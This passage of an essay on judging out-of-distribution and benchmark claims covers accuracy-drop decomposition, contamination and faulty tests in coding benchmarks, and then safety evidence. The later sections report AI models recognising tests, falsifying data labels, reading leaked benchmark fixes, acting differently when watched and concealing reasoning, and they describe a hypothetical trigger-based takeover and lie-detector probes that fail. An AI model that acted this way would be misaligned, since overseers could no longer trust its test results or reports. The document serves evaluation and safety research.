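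In a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60, so models that were better on the old data tended to be worse on these images. Their gains on the other images can still outweigh these losses. If a better model loses 1 point on 77% of the images and gains 10 points on the other 23%, its overall accuracy rises by about 1.5 points.

With −0.3 as the cut-off for a negative correlation, the largest subset ranged from 6% of a collection of sketches to 40% of the slides from one Camelyon17 hospital and half of a collection of online comments. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so hard or mislabelled images alone do not explain the negative correlations.

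A search designed to find negative correlations will tend to find them, so it is important to check the result on models the search didn't use. That check shows that the pattern extends to new models, but not that it extends to new images, because the images are the same ones the search used. A correlation of −0.60 also doesn't measure how much accuracy is at stake, since the better models might lose a tenth of a point on the subset or ten points. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write in their final abstract that the line "can be an artifact" of mixing different kinds of cases, where they had written "is often" in an earlier version.

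It is also hard to say what the selected images have in common. In one chest X-ray subset, 68% of the images had a label for a less common condition of the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% of the full set, and the proportions by sex and race differed too. These differences are modest, and most data sets don't record such details. A hospital can't use the subset to decide which of its own patients are at risk. A simpler option is to report accuracy separately for groups the hospital can identify beforehand, such as patients with and without a chest tube.

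### Splitting a drop into parts

Scores for separate groups also help to explain a drop. Suppose a model is right about 95% of X-rays of standing patients, which are easy, and 70% of X-rays taken at the bedside, which are hard. In the test at hospital A, 10% of the images are hard. At hospital B, 50% are. If the model does as well on each kind at B as it did at A, its scores should be

at A: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%

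at B: 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%

Now suppose the evaluator measures 75% at B. The changed mix of images explains 10 points of the 17.5-point drop. Something else must explain the other 7.5 points, such as a change in the relation between the images and the correct diagnoses.

This calculation requires both kinds of image to occur at both hospitals. Without bedside images from A, the evaluator would have no figure to use in place of the 70%. The evaluator also has to define "hard" without looking at the model's answers. If "hard" meant "the model got it wrong", accuracy would be 0% on hard images and 100% on easy ones at every hospital, and the mix of images would explain all of any drop.

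The images within each group have to be comparable too. If B's bedside images are blurrier than A's, part of the 7.5 points comes from a change of mix that the two groups are too coarse to show. If B's doctors label images less carefully than A's, labeling errors also contribute to the 7.5 points, and the model may not have become worse at all.

Sampling error can also be large. With 1,000 test images at A, only 100 are hard, so the 70% measured on them has a standard error of 4.6 points. With another 1,000 images at B, the 95% interval for the unexplained part runs from about 2 to 13 points. An evaluator who expects more hard cases at B should test on more than 100 hard cases at A.

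How much of the drop is attributed to each cause can depend on the order of the calculation. Suppose the model is still right about 95% of the easy images at B but only 55% of the hard ones, which gives the observed 75%. If the evaluator changes the mix first, as above, the lower accuracy on hard images accounts for 7.5 points. If the evaluator starts with A's mix and changes the accuracy first, the score falls from 92.5% to 91%, so the lower accuracy accounts for only 1.5 points and the mix for 16. Both orders are valid, and they give the same result when accuracy falls by the same amount in both groups.

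Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, avoid choosing between the two orders by comparing both places on a shared distribution, made up of cases that are reasonably common in each. Their method, DISDE, divides a drop into three parts:

- More cases that are harder but that were common in training.
- A changed relation between inputs and outcomes, measured on the shared distribution.
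- Poor performance on cases that were rare or absent in training.

*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), which applies the method to consumer panels simulated by language models, gives the formula for the shared distribution. If p_A(x) and p_B(x) are the densities of an input x in the two places, the shared density is proportional to

p_A(x) · p_B(x) / ( p_A(x) + p_B(x) )

The density of the shared distribution is small wherever p_A(x) or p_B(x) is small. Evaluators don't need to know either density, because the classifier in a classifier two-sample test estimates the probability that x comes from B, which is p_B(x) / (p_A(x) + p_B(x)). Weighting each item from A by that probability produces the shared distribution.

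In the X-ray example, about 21% of the images in the shared distribution are hard. With accuracy at B of 95% on easy images and 55% on hard ones, the three parts are 2.6, 3.1 and 11.8 points. The middle part lies between the 1.5 and 7.5 points from the two simpler calculations. The largest part comes from images that are much more common at B than at A, so the developers should probably start by collecting more bedside images. If the middle part were the largest, more images from A would be unlikely to help, and the developers would need newly labelled cases from B.

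Cai and colleagues used the method to guide improvements to models for images and tabular data (records with a fixed set of columns, such as age and occupation). The changed relation deserves particular attention in tabular data. An X-ray usually contains what a doctor needs for the diagnosis, but a person's income also depends on things that no column records. If those things differ between regions, people with identical records will have different incomes. In 2023, Jiashuo Liu and colleagues used tabular data sets to argue that researchers need a language for describing such shifts. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) tested models on 7,650 moves from one place to another in three real data sets, and warns that data from the old place may reveal little about the new one.

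Another check is to score models trained on neither distribution. Miller and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet on the original CIFAR-10 test set and a rebuilt one. Their training should not have given these networks an advantage on the original set, but they still scored somewhat worse on the rebuilt one. Their scores dropped less than those of networks trained on CIFAR-10, so the rebuilt images seem to be partly harder and partly a poor match for what the CIFAR-10 networks had learned.

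### Rewriting "validated out-of-sample at 94%"

Readers can do this analysis only if the report contains the necessary details. *REFORMS* (2023) is a checklist of 32 items, with guidance on each, for research that uses machine learning to answer scientific questions. It puts the items in one document so that researchers working under pressure don't forget any. They include which population a claim is about, whether the training and test data were separate, how uncertain the results are and where the findings might not hold. TRIPOD+AI and CLAIM cover many of the same topics for medical studies, and Farquhar and Gal's template helps researchers describe a shift.

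AIhub's *healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026) proposes BenchmarkCards for people choosing among existing benchmarks. A benchmark's makers use these forms to state its assumptions, so a hospital can check which ones hold for its own patients.

Consider the claim "The model was validated out-of-sample at 94%." It could describe the best of fifty settings in cross-validation, one test on a random tenth of hospital A's archive, or a test at a hospital the developers had never worked with. The 94% might come from 50 images or 50,000. An invented example shows what a better version could look like:

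> The developers tested the finished model once, on 2,000 chest X-rays from hospital A, which also supplied the training data. They had picked 2,000 patients at random, with one image each, and kept them out of training and tuning. The images were on the developers' server throughout. Half the patients were ill. Accuracy was 94% (95% interval 93% to 95%), and it was the same for ill and healthy patients. After finalizing the model, the developers received images of 1,000 consecutive patients from hospital B, which uses a different scanner. Of these patients, 30% were ill. Accuracy was 81% (79% to 83%), with 72% for ill patients and 85% for healthy ones. Four more copies of the model, trained with other random seeds, scored between 76% and 84% at B. Nobody has tested the model at other hospitals or on children.

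This is much longer than the original sentence, but most of it would fit in a table, and an abstract could give just the two scores and their sources. The remark about the server gives readers a reason to be less sure of that score than of hospital B's, because B's images arrived after the model was fixed. The usual formula for the intervals is justified because there is one image per patient, but hospital B's interval doesn't account for differences between B and other hospitals.

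With separate figures for ill and healthy patients, a reader can repeat the calculation from the easy and hard images. The model was equally accurate for both groups at A, so the smaller share of ill patients at B can't explain any of the 13-point drop. A reader can also compare the 81% with the 70% that a program would score by calling everyone at B healthy. A doctor at a third hospital can see that the model missed 28% of ill patients at B, the only new hospital where anyone has tried it.

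## Judging benchmark scores of language models

The developers of the X-ray model could say which images they had trained on and which they had held out, but reports on large language models rarely include this information. Companies train these models on much of the public web and on other material that they mostly don't disclose. They also train them in stages. A model first learns to predict text, then learns from people's ratings of its answers and from tasks that a program can check, such as coding problems. Each stage has its own data, so it's unclear which data "the training distribution" refers to.

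Language models are usually tested on benchmarks written by outside researchers, who often publish them. "Held-out" can only mean that the researchers kept some items secret, because nobody split one collection into training and test parts. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data, and it can happen unintentionally when items are published. Developers can also run a public benchmark as often as they like while building a model. By Sarle's rule, a benchmark used this way is a validation set, as Chatbot Arena was for companies that chose among private variants there.

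Judging a benchmark score still requires asking whether the items could have influenced the model and what distribution they come from. Most of the remedies researchers have tried address only the first question.

### Memory and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI published the set in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. It gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

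One reason was faulty grading. Software engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that does not appear in the bug report. In another, the tests check fixes for three bugs, but the description covers only one.

The other reason was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number.

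Faulty tests lower scores by rejecting correct fixes, whereas contamination raises them by letting a model reproduce memorized answers. These faults need separate remedies, since new problems can still have bad tests and better tests don't remove contamination. They also interact, because a model trained on the original fix can supply a function name that the bug report leaves out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of them mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

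About 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark, are faulty, so a model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%. When OpenAI wrote, the best score was 80.9%. By September 2026, Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents, listed a score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5. If that score covers all 500 problems, the model passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. We can't tell from the score whether it remembered the fixes, guessed what the tests required, or solved problems that were more solvable than the reviewers thought.

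OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training. That goes further than the evidence, since finding that models memorized some problems doesn't show how much this raised their scores. The faulty tests alone would still be reason enough to drop the benchmark.

### New questions that match the old ones

One way to measure the effect of contamination is to write new questions as similar to the old ones as possible and compare the scores. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school maths problems. People wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. Scores fell by up to 8% on the new problems.

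Memorization probably accounts for part of the gap between scores on GSM8k and on the new problems, because models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's own problems also tended to have larger drops (a squared rank correlation of 0.36). Harder new problems alone would not explain that correlation, but it leaves plenty of room for other causes, and the new problems could also have been harder, as the new ImageNet images turned out to be. Even the most overfitted models could still solve new problems. A small drop for a single model could be due to chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points at 80% accuracy on both sets.

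The problems in GSM1k were made to match those in GSM8k as closely as possible, so comparing a model's scores on the two can show whether its GSM8k score was inflated. The comparison doesn't show how well the model does other kinds of maths. The GSM1k results are for models from 2024, and a matched set can reveal inflated scores only while it stays out of the training data.

Later researchers have tried to estimate contamination without writing new questions. *DCR* (2025) reports a contamination figure of 36.1% for the small model Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8k, and an adjusted accuracy of 38.0%. Such an adjustment depends on assumptions about how much exposure to the test questions raises scores, and the direct way to check them is to test the model on new questions.

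Some programming benchmark authors now write the solutions as well as the tasks. According to *SWE-at-Scale* (2026), the makers of DeepSWE wrote 113 original tasks for 91 open-source projects and did not add their solutions to the projects. A model therefore can't have learned those solutions from a project's public history, although it may know the surrounding code well.

### Questions newer than the training data

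Evaluators can also use dates to rule out contamination. LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, records when each problem appeared, so an evaluator can score a model only on problems newer than its training data. SWE-rebench, which *SWE-at-Scale* also describes, keeps collecting new tasks from GitHub.

A model may score lower on newer problems because its training data contained the older ones (contamination) or because contests have become more difficult. Comparing models with different training dates on the same problems can help separate these explanations. If each model's score falls on problems published after its own training date, contamination is the likely cause. If every model's score falls on problems from the same month onward, the problems probably changed.

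The method also requires knowing when the model's training data ends. Companies publish a "knowledge cutoff" for each model, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) warns that this date is a guideline for users, not a guarantee. It may apply only to the first stage of training, while ratings collected later carry information about later events. One version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023. When told in its instructions that the cutoff was in November, it correctly dated a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi to 15 November. The paper adds that this could have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit.

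Test data from after a model's release is safer than data from after its stated training cutoff, as long as the model's weights don't change after release. Even then, the company may add newer facts to the standing instructions that the model receives with every question. Using data from a few months after the stated cutoff is a compromise, but it saves less time than it used to because companies have been releasing models closer to their cutoffs.

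Tests of forecasting have further problems. Researchers usually backtest a model on past events that it supposedly doesn't know about. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways for the answers to leak:

- **The choice of questions.** In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if a researcher in 2025 includes the question because its answer is known, the answer must be no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published data set, and 10% in another, had a similar flaw.
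- **Search engines.** Many forecasting systems can look things up, with a filter that is supposed to exclude later pages. But pages change without getting a new date, and today's search engine decides which old pages matter. A search for "wuhan" limited to the time before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became world famous only during the pandemic.
- **Questions written afterwards.** News reports cover things that happened. One set of questions generated from them asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

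These flaws need not involve the model's training data, so a perfectly reliable cutoff date would not fix them. The remedy is to ask about events that have not happened yet and wait for the outcomes. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that the flaws inflated published results, only that the results are hard to trust.

Waiting for events to resolve also doesn't show whether a model will do well on other kinds of questions. In ForecastBench, a benchmark considered cleaner than most, 3,353 of 6,402 questions were about security and defence, and nearly all of those came from one database of armed conflicts. A model could do well on them and still be poor at forecasting elections. Many questions from the same period can also depend on one event. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a model that treated one outcome as certain had roughly an even chance of scoring very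 well on the political questions for 2025.

### The three parts of SWE-bench Pro

Keeping test items private avoids the need to know what a model was trained on. SWE-bench Pro, made by the data company Scale AI, has one public part and two private ones. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 programming tasks from 41 code repositories, which hold each project's code and its history. The reference solutions change 107 lines of code on average. The scores below come from Scale's own tests as of autumn 2026.

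| Part | Tasks | Source of the code | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 public repositories | 61.5% |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other public repositories | None published |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private repositories bought from start-ups | 51.5% |

All the public and held-out code in SWE-bench Pro has a "copyleft" licence, which requires people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to discourage companies from training on it. That expectation seems only partly right, because OpenAI's memory check found some contamination, though much less than in SWE-bench Verified. No model reproduced a complete fix.

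The held-out part contains the same kind of code as the public part, but from different repositories. If developers train a model on the 731 published tasks, or keep adjusting it until it does well on them, its score on the public part should rise above its score on the held-out part. A large gap would therefore suggest overfitting to the published tasks.

A small gap between the public and held-out scores would be less informative than it seems. The held-out tasks are secret, but their source repositories and the original fixes are on the public web. A model may have learned those fixes along with the ones in the public part, which would inflate both scores equally. Outsiders also can't compare the two scores, because results on the held-out part will not appear on the public leaderboards, according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's official page.

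The commercial code was never on the public web, so contamination is much less likely. But it is also a different kind of code, written by small companies for their own products. A lower score on it could mean that contamination inflated the score on public code, that the model was trained on less code of this kind, or that these particular tasks are harder.

Comparing the two scores also requires that Scale tested the model in the same way both times. A better harness, the software that lets a model read files and run commands, can raise the score a lot. Morph has copied Scale's commercial scores and noted which harness each model used. Four models used the same harness on both parts.

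| Model | Public | Commercial | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% ± 3.1 | 51.5% ± 5.5 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% ± 3.6 | 43.4% ± 6.0 | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% ± 3.6 | 44.7% ± 6.1 | 10.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% ± 3.6 | 47.1% ± 6.1 | 4.8 |

Combining the error bars gives a margin of about seven points on each drop. Only the drop for GPT-5.4 exceeds this margin, so the drop for Claude Opus 4.6 could be chance. The true margins are probably wider, because tasks from the same repository are related and the two parts contain only 11 and 18 repositories.

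Comparing scores from different test conditions can make the drop look much larger. Scale Labs first reported that GPT-5 fell from 23.1% on the public part to 14.9% on the commercial part. The same page now lists GPT-5 at 41.8% on the public part, presumably because Scale changed the limits on cost and number of steps. Comparing that figure with the old commercial score would give a drop of 27 points instead of 8.

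Scores on the held-out part would help to explain the drops. If a model scored 60% on the public part, 58% on the held-out part and 48% on the commercial part, only two points of the drop could be due to exposure to the published tasks. The other ten would come from the different code, or from fixes that the model had learned from public repositories. If it instead scored 49% on the held-out part, exposure to the published tasks would probably be the main cause.

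The commercial score is the most relevant of the three for a company choosing a model for its own private code, whatever the reason for the drop. But it covers only code from 18 start-ups, so it is not a reliable guide for a bank with forty-year-old software.

### Broken tasks and answers left on the disk

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. An automated review, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of the 731 broken, and a panel of engineers found 249. Most of the faults had also been found in SWE-bench Verified, such as tests that require details the instructions leave out. Some tests passed incomplete fixes, so the errors don't all lower scores.

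This grading fault is not evidence for or against contamination, and it is not limited to one benchmark. Terminal-Bench, a project that tests AI agents, collected the hardest tasks from more than 30 benchmarks, and human reviewers rejected about a third of them as broken. As models improve, a growing share of the tasks they still fail will be faulty. The last few points on a benchmark can then measure how well a model guesses what will pass the tests.

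Scale released a checked version of the public part in September 2026, with 642 tasks. Scores on it are not comparable with scores on the original 731 tasks. Scores that companies get with their own harnesses are also not comparable with Scale's. For example, Morph lists a company-harness score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, more than 28 points above the best result in Scale's tests.

An answer can also leak during the test. SWE-bench Pro tasks came with each project's full history, which included the real fix. Morph cites a report from March 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 looked up the fix in 21 of 100 tasks. The maintainers of the harness closed the report within a week, but it is not known which of Scale's published scores came from the repaired version. Keeping the tasks secret would not have prevented this, because the model could find the fix without having seen the task in training.

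### Private games that differ on purpose

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games on a coloured grid. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and even the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models over the internet, and 55 fully private games for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and, in the foundation's words, "intentionally out-of-distribution" relative to them, whereas the held-out part of SWE-bench Pro is meant to resemble the public part.

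The previous version followed the usual rule. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) says its public and private sets came from "demonstrably similar distributions" in difficulty, so that a score on one would predict a score on the other. The foundation now thinks this made the benchmark easy to defeat. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles and try to solve them, check the solutions automatically, train the model on the successful attempts, and repeat this millions of times. The model will then have trained on puzzles much like the private ones, even though none of those has leaked.

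The foundation believes that this happened, accidentally or deliberately. As evidence, it cites a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of numbers and correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The benchmark uses those colours, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training. It doesn't show that anyone had generated millions of them, or how much of the model's score depended on that training.

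Keeping the private games secret addresses only the first question, as does a fresh draw of patients from hospital A. Making them different from the public games is an attempt to address the second, but it means that a public score no longer predicts a private one. The foundation accepts this drawback and never reports public scores on its official leaderboard. To show how little public scores mean, it released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

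A gap between public and private scores would also be ambiguous, since the private games are both different and harder. Human results partly control for this. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. It scores a model on each level by squaring the ratio of a good human player's action count to the model's, so a model that takes ten times as many actions gets 1%.

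When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. A model can complete several levels inefficiently and still score close to zero, so this doesn't mean that it completed one game in 200. With a specialized harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game but stayed at 0% on another. This mainly shows how much results vary from game to game, because neither game was among the three that the foundation says the harness builders worked from. The foundation nevertheless takes it as proof that such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games.

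### Whether anything is still out-of-distribution

Some people think that "out-of-distribution" has lost its meaning for models trained on the web. Their training data covers nearly every subject in nearly every format, so almost any test item will resemble something in it. Sketches, for example, were new to models trained on ImageNet but not to CLIP. Since companies don't disclose their training data, outsiders can't show that a test item is unlike all of it. New formats also don't stay new for long if developers can produce millions of imitations to train on.

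Others reply that "out-of-distribution" describes a relation between two distributions, and is clear as long as the writer names both. For example, ARC-AGI-3's private games are out-of-distribution relative to its public games. The ARC Prize Foundation made both sets, and the difference between them doesn't depend on what Google or OpenAI trained on. Farquhar and Gal's advice to state what changed and what stayed the same also applies here.

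The second view seems right to me as a matter of definition, because a distribution includes how often things occur. Suppose one training document in a million is about an old programming language, and a bank uses the model only for work in that language. The training data covers the language, but the bank's work is very far from the training distribution, and the model may be bad at it.

The first view is right that outsiders can't check an unqualified claim such as "We tested the model out-of-distribution" if nobody outside the company knows the distribution. But they also can't check the claim that training covers almost everything, and that claim fits poorly with the ARC-AGI-3 results of March 2026. Either training did not cover the games in that benchmark, or covering the ideas behind them was not enough. A later high score would not settle the matter, because developers may have trained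 on similar games by then.

Developers can identify the training data to compare a benchmark against more easily than outsiders can, at least for the stages of training they control. Cognition's *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports checking that the coding tasks used to train its model shared no repositories with SWE-bench Pro. The benchmark's repositories are therefore new relative to those tasks, though the model could still have been trained on the same code at an earlier stage.

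Outsiders can describe the test data instead. A buyer learns more from "Muse Spark 1.1 solved 51.5% of 276 tasks from 18 start-ups' private code" than from "51.5% out-of-distribution", and the first description remains accurate even if the model's training data included much similar code.

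## Judging evidence about the safety of AI systems

A developer who calls an AI system safe is making a claim about how it will behave in use, usually including things it should almost never do, such as deleting a customer's files or misreporting its own work. Most of the evidence comes from tests before release, so it raises the same questions as a benchmark score. The worst failures may also be too rare to appear in a test, and the system may behave differently because it recognises the test. These two problems matter less for X-rays or arithmetic.

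### Which distributions have to match

In 2020, two AI safety researchers, Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, discussed online what i.i.d. data can guarantee about safety. Both used "validation" to mean checking a model. By Sarle's rule, their validation data is a test set as long as nobody uses it to choose a model.

Hubinger pointed out that when deployment cases are i.i.d. with the validation data, the failure rate in validation limits the failure rate in deployment. For cases unlike the training data, even a perfect training score does not rule out failures. Many solutions fit the training data, and the model's behaviour on unfamiliar cases depends on which one the training process happens to favour, as with the 50 copies of one ImageNet network. He argued that developers should aim for systems whose answers they can still check after release, and should check a random sample of those answers.

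Shah asked how this differed from using a validation set. Checking a random sample of real cases splits the deployment data into a checked and an unchecked part with the same distribution, so the result for the checked part applies to the unchecked part even if the training data came from somewhere else. Hubinger agreed that what matters for safety is whether the validation data matches the deployment data. Shah added that developers still want the training data to match the deployment data, because that makes the score high.

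Suppose hospital B uses the model trained at hospital A, and each month its doctors check the model's output for 500 randomly chosen patients. The accuracy they measure is a fair estimate of the model's accuracy on B's other patients that month. If the model relies on the scanner mark, its accuracy will be about 50%, and B will know to stop using it. Training on B's images would probably raise the accuracy, but it wouldn't make the estimate better.

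Some questions take too many resources to answer independently. For these, Hubinger suggested that a checker could read the model's justification and judge whether it is convincing. Shah replied that this assumes people are right whenever they are convinced. Hubinger shared the concern, but noted that other proposals for supervising advanced AI depend on similar assumptions.

Hubinger also objected that deployment data is never truly i.i.d. with earlier data, because a model may be able to detect that it is now in use. The standard example involves RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Shah imagined a model that forecasts COVID cases correctly until someone factors the number. The model then predicts a billion cases and takes over the world while everyone stays home. Developers can't include this trigger in a test because they don't know the factors.

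Shah accepted that perfectly i.i.d. data is unattainable but saw no advantage in Hubinger's random checks. A model that changes its behavior only after a signal would pass every check before it, just as it would pass a validation set. Hubinger thought checkers could reject answers whose justification depends on something irrelevant, such as the date. Shah suspected that this would require a way to see what the model computes.

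Shah seems right that random checks are effectively a test set. One practical advantage over most safety tests is that they use real cases. If the checker picks a case after the model has answered, nothing in the input can reveal the check. But the result applies only to the period from which the cases came, and a check after the fact is too late if the failure does irreversible harm. Developers therefore also need tests before release, which are harder to make realistic.

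### No failures in a thousand trials

Even a perfect sample of real cases leaves rare failures open. Suppose a model fails in a share p of cases. It passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np is close to −ln 0.05, which is about 3. With 95% confidence, the failure rate is therefore at most about

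3/n

If a system has no failures in 1,000 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. An assistant that failed at that rate and handled a million tasks a day would fail 3,000 times a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a developer's report on a model's tests and risks, describes a failure that a smaller test could easily have missed. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave the model a simulated research task, and the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%). At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would miss the failure about 18% of the time, and a test of 100 runs would miss it about 84% of the time.

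The bound also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. Trials that resemble each other also provide less evidence than independent ones. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which describes tests built from many variants of three scenarios, in which the model might commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. If all variants of a scenario had the same outcome, thousands of runs without a failure would provide only as much evidence as three independent trials, for which the exact formula gives an upper bound of 63%.

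A failure rate also counts every failure equally. Two assistants might each fail once in 1,000 tasks, one by misnaming a file and the other by sending a customer's savings to a stranger. Hubinger thought a good estimate of average behaviour was a big gain, but said that safety still needs guarantees about the worst case. Random sampling can't provide those guarantees, so developers also search for failures using unusually difficult or tempting tasks. This can find failures that sampling would miss, but the failure rate on these tasks is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

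### Models that recognise tests

Hubinger's objection was largely theoretical in 2020. In October 2025, Nolan's *‘I think you’re testing me’* reported that, according to Anthropic's system card, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood when it was being tested. That month Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the blackmail, murder and framing scenarios, because the model had shown clear signs of recognising all three as tests. The company expected that the model had also recognised them in many runs without saying so, and did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in real emergencies.

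Later models also recognise tests. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than its predecessors, and that its internal activity appears to largely separate tests from real use. So far the company has found only modest effects on behaviour. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment (how far it behaves as its developers intend), given this awareness and the short testing period.

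Evaluation awareness is a form of distribution shift, since test inputs contain signs of testing that real inputs lack. Drawing the test prompts at random doesn't remove those signs. Suppose a company writes 50,000 scenarios and tests a model on a random 10,000. The model recognises all of them as tests and behaves perfectly, but it would misbehave in 1% of similar real tasks. Having seen no failures, the company calculates an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. That bound is correct for the 40,000 unused scenarios, but the failure rate in real use is about 33 times higher.

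Using real tasks makes a test more realistic, but rerunning them can introduce new signs that it is a test. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had GPT-6 Astra write a new ending. Another language model imitated the responses of the tools Astra tried to use. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of the reruns, compared with 0.76% of the original records, which came from several models. OpenAI puts more weight on a direct comparison, in which a language model saw a real record and a rerun and had to pick the real one. It chose the rerun 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

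A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so discarding every run in which it mentions one is not enough. The lack of a mention is especially weak evidence that Astra did not recognise a test, because OpenAI found that Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may take risks it would otherwise avoid. In some earlier security incidents, models took unauthorised actions after wrongly stating that parts of a real environment were fake. Evaluators therefore can't assume that the true failure rate is higher than the measured one. If a model reasons about its grading during a test, OpenAI suggests treating that test much like a contaminated one.

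### Lie detectors and the word "not"

A detector that reads a model's internal state could help if the model's words and behaviour in tests are unreliable. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from these numbers whether a statement is true. Past work on these probes shows that a score on held-out data can miss a lot.

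In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on simple statements about several topics and tested them on a topic they had left out. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this with a larger language model in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). Their probes classified 81% to 83% of statements correctly on the held-out topic of scientific facts. This was a stricter test than a random split because the probes had not been trained on any statements from that topic.

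Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18%, so ignoring it doesn't fully explain the result. When they added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlated with truth in the training statements but not in general. Testing on a held-out topic couldn't reveal this because its statements had the same form as the training statements.

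In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) responded with a classifier designed to handle negation. It distinguished simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy and detected more complex lies with 95% accuracy. This made progress on the failure Levinstein and Herrmann had found, but later studies found other failures. In *Did You Lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared models instructed to lie with 13 models they had trained to lie. Every detector based on activations or word probabilities did much worse on the trained models, which are arguably closer to what safety researchers worry about, since a dangerous model might lie without being told to.

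A probe meant to detect false answers can also detect the instructions that accompany them instead. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three language models. Each model answered every question once as an ordinary assistant and once while playing a character with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The false answers always came with instructions to play the character, so a probe could identify them by detecting those instructions. In a second test, the researchers removed that clue by putting both the true and the false answer after the instructions.

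In another test, the true answer broke a rule. For example, the instructions were to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rank "(13)" above "[11]". The table gives AUCs for four of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| How the researchers trained the probe | Original instructions | Same character's instructions for both answers | True answer breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
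| On the model's reply when asked if it had lied | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| On plain and negated statements, in chat form | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| On true and false replies to the same instructions | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| On plain and negated statements, plus questions with orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

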